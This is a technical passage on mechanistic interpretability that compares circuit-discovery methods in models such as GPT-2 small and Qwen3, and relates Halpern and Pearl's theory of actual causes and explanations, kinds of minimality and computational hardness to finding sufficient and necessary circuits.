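The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, subject–verb agreement, two-digit addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. The table gives the average recognition score over the 15 combinations of model and task.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
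| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one default setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Gradient estimate of noising (EAP) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The top row's score is inflated because the researchers picked the best of many settings using the same score that the table reports. The default setting, a fairer comparison, scores almost the same as noising one head at a time. Matryoshka Attribution trains by noising everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does. It had the highest worst-case faithfulness of any method, 0.42, but a much lower average on kill and net. Training for sufficiency and training for necessity thus ranked the same heads differently.

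The default settings for all three models pin no witnesses, so the near tie is between sampled sets and single heads and provides no evidence about witnesses. To isolate the effect of each setting, the researchers fitted a statistical model to their 572 training runs. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores in GPT-2 and Llama, but only by about half a standard deviation of the estimate, which is weak evidence of any change. In Qwen3, it lowered kill by 1.8 standard deviations and faithfulness by 2.5 but raised net by 0.7. Settings with pinned witnesses had Qwen3's best net score on all five tasks.

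This result is disappointing for the method, but it is weaker evidence against the theory. If the input switches on $A$, $A$ switches on $C$, and $C$ switches on the output, then noising $A$ ends the behavior, but noising $A$ while $C is pinned has no effect. Halpern and Pearl's definition still counts $A$ as a cause because it allows an empty witness set, but a rule that pins everything downstream misses $A$. Such a rule would also miss much of what the S-inhibition heads do, since they work by influencing the name movers. A faithful circuit needs these heads, so this may be why faithfulness suffered.

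The kill measure has another problem as a test of the theory, because the researchers compute it without pinning anything. If a ranking correctly puts the name movers first, removing its top heads does little damage because the unpinned backups can take over. A method could therefore identify the actual causes and still score badly on kill.

The experiments give some support to testing heads in sets. In all three models, training on sets of decreasing size improved every measure compared with training on single heads, although each estimated gain was less than one standard deviation.

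### Halpern and Pearl's definition of explanation

Halpern and Pearl distinguish a cause from an explanation, and the difference matters for redundant components. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, give the version from Halpern's 2016 book. An explanation is relative to a set $\mathcal{K}$ of situations that someone considers possible. $X = x$ explains an outcome $\varphi$ if:

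1. In every situation in $\mathcal{K}$, setting $X$ to $x$ produces $\varphi$.
2. In every situation in $\mathcal{K}$ where $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both hold, some part of $X = x$ is part of an actual cause of $\varphi$.
3. No smaller part of $X = x$ satisfies these two conditions.
4. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both hold in at least one situation in $\mathcal{K}$.

For a circuit, we can let $\mathcal{K}$ contain the clean and corrupted prompts. The requirement of sufficiency then includes a denoising test, since setting the components to their clean values has to produce the behavior on the corrupted prompt too. Applied to the small networks from earlier sections, the two definitions give:

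| Network | Actual cause of the output | Explanation of the output |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ by itself, and $B$ by itself | $A$ and $B$ together |
| $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ and $B$ together | $A$ by itself, and $B$ by itself |
| $A$ with backup $B$ | $A$ | $A$ |

In the OR network, the cause is the smallest breaking set, while each explanation is a minimal sufficient set. The same theory therefore uses a necessity-style criterion for causes and a sufficiency-style criterion for explanations. Both definitions leave out the idle backup.

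Chockler and Halpern defend allowing several separate explanations. A photo might be classified as a cat because of the ears and nose, or because of the tail and hind paws, and either explanation should be acceptable. They contrast this with a definition by Mothilal and colleagues (2021), which requires an explanation to contain an entire actual cause. If three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote, only the three votes together count as an explanation under that definition.

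Few explanations hold in every situation, so the theory also allows partial ones, graded by two probabilities. $\beta$ is the probability that setting $X$ to $x$ produces the outcome, and $\alpha$ is the probability that $X = x$ is involved in causing the outcome, given that $X = x$ and the outcome both hold.

These grades depend heavily on the situations in $\mathcal{K}$ and their probabilities. Suppose a classifier is used to detect brain tumors in scans from the general population. Almost every scan shows no tumor, so a single unremarkable pixel can explain the answer "no tumor" with high $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Chockler and Halpern suggest using scans from patients whose doctors suspect a tumor and requiring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to cover all the likely tumor sites. A circuit researcher's choice of prompts affects the grades in the same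 way.

### Sufficient and necessary pixels

Researchers have mostly applied these definitions to the inputs of image classifiers. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a simpler version for a single image, because considering a whole set of situations gave less intuitive results. It defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when we mask all the others, which is a faithfulness test on pixels.

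*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) adds a necessity test, which masks the chosen pixels and checks whether the label changes. Kelly and Chockler call a set of pixels complete if it passes both the sufficiency and necessity tests and no smaller set inside it does. Their algorithm ranks pixels by estimated influence and adds them in order until the classifier gives the original label to the chosen pixels alone but not to the remaining ones.

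Across three classifiers, about 4% of an image was enough to keep the label. A set needed about 53% of the image to be sufficient and necessary and also match the classifier's original confidence. Necessity explains only part of that increase, because matching the confidence can also require more pixels. In a photo of a washbasin, a complete set gave the right label with 76% confidence, compared with 60% for the whole image, and the algorithm had to add pixels to bring the confidence back down. Similarly, a circuit with more than 100% faithfulness scores higher than the whole network on the measure being used.

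Adding pixels can also change the label. In one photo of a ladybug, a small patch was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photo changed it to "newt", and the whole photo was again labelled "ladybug". In cases like this, the sufficient part and the necessary part need not overlap. Suppose a network gives the right answer with $A$ alone, the wrong one with $A$ and $C$, and the right one with $A$, $B$ and $C$. Then $\{A\}$ is sufficient and $\{B\}$ is necessary. A transformer could behave like this if $C$ were a head that suppressed the answer and $B$ a head that counteracted $C$.

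These applications don't show that the theory works inside a network, because one pixel does not cause another. Chockler and Halpern prove that when the parts are independent in this way and the outcome could have been different, the condition about actual causes follows from the others. An explanation is then a minimal sufficient set. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) proves that several definitions of sufficiency become equivalent under independence, as do several definitions of dependence and of causation. Witnesses make no difference in such a model. Attention heads do affect one another, so the differences between the definitions matter inside a network.

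Beckers shows what an explanation should add when its parts interact. Suppose a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000, where savings are the initial deposit plus 30% of income. Someone with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. But if the bank explains only that this income and deposit are enough, the applicant might spend 20,000 of the savings and no longer qualify. The explanation should include the condition that the applicant leave the savings alone.

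Beckers therefore defines a sufficient explanation as the values that guarantee the outcome, together with the network of variables that must stay undisturbed for them to do so. A circuit diagram with edges provides some of this information, but a ranked list of heads does not.

Beckers defines an actual cause as part of such an explanation, provided that some alternative value would have made the explanation worse. Suppose a fire sets off the sprinklers and the building survives. The fire guarantees survival as long as the sprinklers work. Without a fire, the building would have been guaranteed to survive whether or not the sprinklers worked, so the fire did not cause it to survive.

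### Averaging instead of searching

Urbaniak and colleagues provide a way to estimate causal responsibility when there are too many witness sets to check. Their method, Probabilistic Causal Impact, is the source of the averaging in *Slaying the Hydra*. To score one variable, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw the random background conditions.
2. Draw a set of suspected causes that includes the variable, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
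3. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values and check whether the outcome stays the same.
4. Run it again with the suspects at alternative values and check whether the outcome changes.
5. Count a success if both happen.

The score is the share of successes multiplied by the probability of drawing a set that includes the variable. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the variable is an actual cause by Halpern's definition. The score comes in degrees, whereas Halpern's definition only classifies a variable as a cause or not.

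In their main example, the bank that rejected Alice now checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. The table gives three measures of how responsible Alice's gender and her bad credit are for her rejection.

| Measure | Gender | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.045 | 0.180 |
| Causal impact without a witness | 0.210 | 0.240 |
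| Causal impact, with "failed a credit check" as a witness | 0.263 | 0.199 |

The witness reverses the order, as it does with the name movers and their backups. The published causal impact scores are two-thirds of what the procedure above would give, because the worked example averages the two runs separately, but the ranking is the same.

The ranking depends on how often we hold the witness fixed. Urbaniak and colleagues do so in half of the draws. On their numbers, credit would come first again if they did so in fewer than about 16% of draws. The analyst also chooses the suspects, the possible witnesses and the alternative values. These choices are at least explicit, but a single score can hide how much it depends on them.

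### How far can the theory be trusted in a real network?

Exact search is infeasible for any real language model. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues, it ran out of time at about 17 variables. Sampling handled somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour, and it identified the right causes more than 85% of the time with up to about 60 variables. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, at the very top of that range, and 32,000 edges, far beyond it. Sampling can also miss a dependence that only a rare witness set reveals, and in the worst case it is as slow as exact search. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* proves that its exact algorithm, which considers only variables upstream of the effect, never misses a cause. Nearly every component of a transformer is upstream of the output, so this restriction would exclude very little.

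A more basic worry is that the tests may put the network into states that no prompt would produce. When we noise the name movers and pin the backups, the backups keep the outputs they had when the name movers were working, but the residual stream lacks the name movers' usual output. Each pinned value did occur on the prompt, but not alongside this altered residual stream.

Urbaniak and colleagues' approach can give far-fetched circumstances less weight. In their example, someone drops a match far from a gas station, but the match lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts a fire. A definition that requires only that some witness exists treats this the same as dropping the match beside a pump. Weighting the witness sets could distinguish the two cases. But *Slaying the Hydra* draws witnesses uniformly from the downstream heads, so it gives plausible and implausible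 combinations equal weight.

The choice of variables also limits what pinning can achieve. The main experiments in *Slaying the Hydra* use only attention heads as candidates and witnesses, so the MLP layers and layer normalization can still change. Rushing and Nanda found that both contribute to self-repair, so a head's measured effect can include some compensation even when every later head is pinned. Pinning the MLP layers too would block more of this compensation, but it would also block any normal influence that passes through them.

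An actual cause is a cause on one prompt, while a circuit is supposed to explain a behavior across many. One way to connect the two is to require an effect to recur. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) suggests calling an event necessary only if changing it alters the outcome in at least a chosen share of states. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)*, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, proposes counting how often each component is an actual cause and grouping prompts with similar causes, but it describes its own program for this as a placeholder. *Slaying the Hydra* averages each effect over a task's prompt pairs, so its figure of 1.16 for the name movers does not show on how many sentences they were the cause.

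## How small should an explanation be?

Halpern and Pearl's definition accepts an explanation only if no smaller part of it would suffice. Circuit researchers want a similar guarantee, because a circuit that contains most of the network explains little, but their search algorithms often provide a much weaker one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of "minimal".

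### Four kinds of minimality

Each definition applies to a circuit that is already sufficient, by whatever test the researcher has chosen.

- **Quasi-minimal:** the circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it insufficient.
- **Locally minimal:** removing any single component makes it insufficient.
- **Subset-minimal:** removing any group of components makes it insufficient, so the circuit is a minimal sufficient set.
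- **Cardinally minimal:** no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

Their example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1. It has six components, and its output is their XOR (written $\oplus$), which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \qquad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \qquad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

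The network outputs $x_2$ because $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$. A circuit is sufficient if it also outputs $x_2$ on all four possible inputs when the components outside it are set to 0.

| Circuit | Strongest kind of minimality | Why it is not the next kind |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1, v_6$ | Quasi-minimal | $v_6$ is superfluous |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Locally minimal | $v_2$ and $v_3$ can go together |
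| $v_2, v_4$ | Subset-minimal | $v_1$ alone is smaller |
| $v_1$ | Cardinally minimal | |

In the second row, removing only $v_2$ makes the output wrong because nothing cancels $v_3$, but removing both leaves the output correct. Hadad and colleagues illustrate quasi-minimality with the circuit $v_1$ to $v_5$ instead of the pair in the first row. That circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

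Quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement. All six components together satisfy it, because the network fails without $v_1$. Any network that contains one individually necessary component is therefore a quasi-minimal circuit for its own behavior.

Wang and colleagues' conditional test of minimality does not fit on this scale. In the OR network, the pair $A$ and $B$ passes the test but isn't even quasi-minimal, because either component can be removed if the other stays. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* shows that a circuit can meet Wang and colleagues' formulas for faithfulness, completeness and minimality even when a smaller circuit inside it also meets them.

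### What a greedy search guarantees

A greedy search deletes components one at a time, and it produces a locally minimal circuit if it continues until no remaining component can be deleted. With $n$ components, this can take about $n^2/2$ tests, or about 500 million for the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes only about $\log_2 n$ tests, or 15 for the same network. We put the components in some order and delete them from the front. The behavior is present when we have deleted nothing and absent when we have deleted everything, so at least one deletion along the way must break it. A binary search finds such a deletion by repeatedly halving the range.

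In the XOR network, a greedy search deletes $v_6$ and then stops, whatever order it uses. It returns five components, although one would do.

This cannot happen if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass then gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search kept a component $c$ because the circuit at that stage was insufficient without it. Any subset of the final circuit that lacks $c$ is also a subset of that insufficient circuit, so by monotonicity it is insufficient too, and $c$ has to stay. Strevens's removal procedure has the same guarantee, because adding a premise never destroys an entailment.

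### Circuits that hold over a whole range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues look for a test of sufficiency that is monotonic. Instead of sampling some inputs and using one replacement value for each omitted component, they require

$$\|f_C(z \mid \overline{C} = \alpha) - f(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z \text{ and every } \alpha \text{ reachable on } Z'$$

Here $f$ is the network, and $f_C$ is the circuit with the components outside it, $\overline{C}$, fixed at the values $\alpha$. These can be any values that the omitted components take together on some input in $Z'$. $Z$ contains every input within a small distance of some chosen examples. To check infinitely many cases, the researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network and use a program called α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs.

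They prove that this test is monotonic if $Z'$ contains $Z$ and if combining activations from different inputs in $Z'$ always gives a state that a single input could produce. Under these conditions, adding a component to the circuit fixes that component at its normal value, which the test already covered, so the test covers fewer possibilities for a larger circuit.

Redundant components can violate the second condition. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ always carry the same value and the output is $x + P - Q$. If we leave both out of the circuit and take their values from another input, they still cancel, so the direct path from $x$ is sufficient. If we then add only $P$ to the circuit, $P$ and $Q$ come from different inputs and no longer cancel, so the larger circuit is insufficient.

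The experiments use four small image networks, with neurons or convolutional filters as components. The table compares circuits from ordinary sampling with circuits that the program certified for every input in $Z$. Both methods set omitted components to zero.

| Dataset | Components | Average size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout $Z$ | Average size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
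| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 |

Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the range, and adding just a few components fixed them. But certification took an average of 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took a fraction of a second. These programs are still far from being able to handle language models.

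In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the replacement values instead of the inputs. Circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements held across the whole range in only 33% to 63% of cases. The certified circuits for CIFAR-10 held across the whole range but contained about 66 of the 72 filters. The uncertified circuits were almost as large, so certification was not the main reason for the certified circuits' size.

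### Breaking sets and sufficient sets

Monotonicity also gives an exact relation between necessity and sufficiency. A set of components is a breaking set if removing all of them together ends the behavior. If we use the same threshold for necessity and sufficiency, a set $B$ is a breaking set exactly when the components outside it are insufficient.

Two sets meet if they share at least one component. If sufficiency is monotonic, the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that meet every breaking set. To prove this, let $N$ be the set of all candidate components.

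1. Suppose $S$ is sufficient and does not meet $B$. Then $S$ lies inside $N \setminus B$, so $N \setminus B$ is sufficient by monotonicity, and $B$ is not a breaking set. So a sufficient set meets every breaking set.
2. Suppose $S$ is not sufficient. Then $N \setminus S$ is a breaking set, and $S$ does not meet it. So a set that meets every breaking set is sufficient.

A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it overlaps every breaking set, so the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal sets that overlap every breaking set. Likewise, the minimal breaking sets are the minimal sets that overlap every sufficient set.

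For example, suppose a behavior requires component 1, component 2, and at least one of components 3 and 4:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the minimal sufficient sets? | $\{1,2,3\}$ and $\{1,2,4\}$ |
| What are the minimal breaking sets? | $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ |
| Which components are individually necessary? | 1 and 2 |
| Which components are relevant, meaning they belong to some minimal sufficient set? | All four |

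A set that contains at least one component from each of $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ must include $\{1,2,3\}$ or $\{1,2,4\}$, which are the two minimal sufficient sets. Depending on the criterion, the explanation could have one, two, three or four components. Component 1 is enough if we want the smallest set whose removal ends the behavior. Components 1 and 2 are the individually necessary ones, but they can't produce the behavior without 3 or 4.

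A component is individually necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, and relevant if it belongs to at least one. If every minimal breaking set has just one member, there is only one minimal sufficient set, and it contains exactly the individually necessary components. The necessary and relevant components are then the same, and all the criteria agree. The criteria disagree when a breaking set with more than one member, such as $\{3,4\}$, has no smaller breaking set inside it.

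*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a related result for the inputs to a decision system. A set of inputs is sufficient if it determines the system's decision in every situation that can arise. If every combination of input values can occur, the individually necessary inputs form the only minimal sufficient set. If some combinations cannot occur, there may be several minimal sufficient sets. For example, if two inputs always have the same value, either can replace the other. The same is true of components $A$ and $B$ in the OR network, which both always copy $X$.

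Simas also shows that the size of a sufficient set depends on which cases it must cover. A digit classifier divides each image into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 blocks were enough to determine its predictions, but 15 were necessary when any combination of values was allowed. The size of a minimal circuit can similarly depend on the prompts.

### Using breaking sets to bound a circuit's size

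Hadad and colleagues state the relation only for the smallest sets. They prove that, for a monotonic test, a smallest set that intersects every breaking set is a cardinally minimal circuit, and a smallest set that intersects every sufficient circuit is a smallest breaking set. Their proof uses the same two steps as the one above, so it needs little change to cover all minimal sets.

One algorithm helps judge how close a circuit is to the smallest possible size. It removes each component from the network on its own, then each pair and each triple, and records which removals end the behavior. It then computes a smallest set that includes at least one component from each recorded removal. Any sufficient circuit must also include at least one component from each, so it can't be smaller than this set. If the set is sufficient, it is a smallest sufficient circuit.

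The researchers tested this on 50 images of digits. No greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, as the theory requires. Some matched it, which proves that the greedy search found the smallest possible circuit in those cases.

They credit the relation to earlier work on formal explanations of classifiers by Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) and Bassan and Katz (2023). In that field, an explanation is a set of input features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take. Fixing one more feature can't undo such a guarantee, so monotonicity always holds. It isn't guaranteed when the parts are network components and the test is ablation.

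### When components work against the behavior

Step 1 of the proof fails if adding components can destroy sufficiency. In the XOR network, removing any one of $v_1$ to $v_5$ changes the output, so each is a breaking set by itself. A set that meets every breaking set must therefore contain all five, yet $v_1$ alone is sufficient. The bound also fails, because the algorithm would return five components when the smallest circuit has one.

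Step 2 never uses monotonicity. A set that meets every breaking set is therefore always sufficient, but it may be much larger than necessary.

Hadad and colleagues call a set blocking if no circuit that avoids it is sufficient. In the XOR network, $\{v_2\}$ is a breaking set but not a blocking set, because $v_1$ is sufficient without it. If we replace breaking sets with blocking sets, the relation holds even without monotonicity. A set intersects every blocking set exactly when it contains a sufficient circuit, so the minimal sets that do so are the minimal sufficient circuits. However, checking whether a set is blocking could require testing every circuit that avoids it, while checking whether it is breaking takes one ablation.

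Real transformers violate monotonicity. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating all 144 heads does less damage than ablating only the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. In models like this, a component can be individually necessary and still be missing from a sufficient circuit.

### How hard is it to find a minimal circuit?

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how the computation needed to find a circuit grows with the size of the network. They use multi-layer perceptrons, treat single neurons as components, and remove neurons by setting them to zero. Each task has one version for a single input and another for all possible inputs.

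| Task | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find a breaking set within a size limit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
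| Find a set within a size limit that meets every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |

A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, we can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but no known algorithm finds one that quickly in every case. NP-hard problems are at least as difficult. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, because even checking a proposed circuit means showing that it doesn't fail on any possible input.

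The last row describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a necessary circuit. Removing it ends the behavior, but it also meets the stronger condition of being a blocking set in Hadad and colleagues' sense.

Most of these tasks remain hard when the network has few layers. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within any percentage of it that we choose. With monotonicity, a single greedy pass would find a subset-minimal circuit for one input. Finding the smallest circuit would still be hard, because finding a smallest set that shares an element with every set on a given list is NP-complete.

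Adolfi and colleagues use these results to explain the mixed record of circuit discovery. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm is a greedy search that runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but these can contain many superfluous components. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this is why published circuits are often larger than necessary and vary with the search settings.

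The explanation is plausible, but hardness is not the only reason for poor results. The XOR network has just 64 possible circuits, few enough to test them all easily, yet a greedy search still returns one five times the necessary size. The hardness results also describe the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the experimental evidence is against it. They also point out that programs for other NP-complete problems, such as logical satisfiability, often work well in practice and could be adapted for the single-input tasks.

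When only a few components may be responsible for a behavior, we can still test whether it survives every combination of removals by trying them all. For the three name mover heads and eight backups in GPT-2 small, that means $2^{11}$, or 2,048, ablations.

### Training a model to have small circuits

We can train a network in which small circuits are more likely to exist, instead of searching harder for them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices between two ways to continue a program.

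For each task, the researchers trained on/off switches to keep as few components as possible while holding the average loss to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. They mean-ablated all the other components. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well overall.

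One circuit, with 12 components and 9 connections, chooses between a single and a double quotation mark at the end of a string. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

Ablating the circuits also severely damaged the model's performance, so the same small part of the model, taken as a whole, was both sufficient and necessary for these simple tasks.

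Minimality is less certain. The search sometimes left in components with negligible effect, which the researchers removed by hand, so its output was not always even locally minimal. The 16-fold difference is between the smallest circuits the search found, and the true minimum sizes are unknown. The trained switches found much smaller circuits than a method that ranks components by their estimated effect on the loss, so circuit size depends heavily on the search method. If the search works better on sparse models, the true difference could be smaller than 16-fold.

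Even these models had some redundancy. In a task about closing nested brackets, two attention layers wrote nearly the same signal to the same place. The researchers deleted the later layer's contribution and scaled up the earlier one's to compensate. As a check, they replaced the later signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier one. On general code, this replacement raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, while deleting the later signal raised it by 0.004, so most of the later signal duplicated the earlier one.

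This resembles merging $A$ and $B$ into one variable in the OR network, which also removed the conflict between the criteria. But rescaling changes the network, so the simplified circuit is sufficient only with a modification that the original model lacks. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling can also hide cases where one component carries several signals, and they used it only where the parts seemed redundant.

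The simplified bracket circuit still led to a correct prediction about the original model. The circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The original model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

Training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training a dense model of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect their method to produce or fully explain the most capable models. Their results show that a transformer can have small circuits for simple tasks, but not that ordinary models do.

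### A circuit that grew to 189 heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) looks for a circuit in an ordinary model, Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt gives example sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for one topic and "bar" for another, and the model has to label a new sentence. About 90 "reader" heads find the examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels. About two dozen "brake" heads work against the most recent label.

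The circuit began with 67 heads that had identified roles. A search for omissions added 12, and another 110 mattered when the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food". The final 189 heads are 16% of the model's heads.

The table shows how far the model's preference for the right label changed when only the chosen heads worked normally. The other heads received outputs from another prompt with the same pair of labels. The preference, measured as a difference in log-probability, was 0.55 in the intact model for simple labels like "foo" and 1.14 for rarer ones like "quil".

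| Heads kept | Change, simple labels | Change, rarer labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 in the circuit | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| 189 in the circuit | +0.89 | +1.26 |
| 189 chosen at random | −0.64 | −0.98 |

The larger circuit more than doubled the preference. Even 189 heads cover only part of the computation, because the test left every head working normally on the examples before the answer.

No single head is necessary. In the study's single-head tests, the largest loss was 0.14, and the largest from a reader was 0.09. Ablating 20 readers together produced a loss of 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers produced none. The study therefore describes groups of heads instead of claiming a minimal set.

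It also gives a reason why the circuit cannot be tiny. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the preference, so a preference of 1.3 needs direct contributions from at least seven heads. But nobody has shown that the smallest sufficient circuit has anywhere near 189 heads.

The heads also differ in the information they carry. After ablating 17 of the 20 readers, the researchers amplified the remaining three fourfold. This recovered about half of the loss for the rarer labels but very little for the simple ones.

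When many components each add a little, the size of a minimal circuit reflects the chosen threshold more than the network. Suppose ten heads contribute equally and it takes any seven of them to meet the threshold. No head is individually necessary, all ten are relevant, and there are 120 minimal sufficient sets. If we lower the threshold so that six heads are enough, every minimal circuit shrinks from seven heads to six, although the model has not changed.

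A search for the smallest sufficient circuit would discard the 24 brakes, because ablating them all nearly triples the preference for the right label. But these heads keep the order of the examples from deciding the answer. Without them, the model favors whichever label came last.

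## What follows if several different circuits are each sufficient?

In the example of ten equal heads, a researcher who publishes one of the 120 minimal sufficient circuits could just as well have published another. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data are compatible with only one set of values for its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

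### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR and has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They explained this network in two ways.

The circuit-first approach began by listing every subnetwork, running each one with all other neurons and connections deleted, and keeping the 85 that made no mistakes. The next step was to interpret each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff that divides its activations into 0s and 1s, and checking that the result is a logical function of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

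In the algorithm-first approach, researchers started with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked that the network and the formula responded the same way. They tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. In a similar network, one neuron is a NAND gate in some interpretations and a NOR gate in others. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1, so both labels are simplifications, and which one applies depends on where we put the cutoff. The circuits counted also didn't have to be minimal. Counting this way in the OR network would give three circuits ($A$, $B$, and both together), but only two are minimal.

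The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first approach, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. In the algorithm-first approach, it rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit.

Changing how the networks were trained affected the number of explanations but didn't remove the problem. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Unbalanced training data led to more circuits, and training to a lower error made little difference.

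Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current criteria do not make explanations identifiable. They acknowledge that language models might be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for alternative circuits, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained an on/off switch for each edge and penalized reusing edges from an earlier circuit. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

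Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. They also found that removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing would give, so each circuit is necessary as a set as well as sufficient. If sufficiency is monotonic, two such circuits must share at least one edge, because otherwise removing one would leave the other intact and the model would still perform the task.

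Even so, the circuits in a collection need not all share a component. In the two-out-of-three network from earlier, the circuits $\{A,B\}$, $\{A,D\}$ and $\{B,D\}$ are each sufficient, and each is necessary as a set. Any two share a component, but no component belongs to all three.

GPT-2 seems different. The circuits found in 20 searches averaged about 930 edges and had 11 in common, and those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' claim that the circuits don't converge on a core.

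Three of the 11 edges achieved 86.7% accuracy on their own. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The circuit contains no edge that could direct the head's attention to a particular name, so the head probably attends to all the words about equally. Because "John" occurs twice, the head would lower the logit of "John" more than that of "Mary". If this is right, the circuit gets the answer by a shortcut that may contribute little in the intact model.

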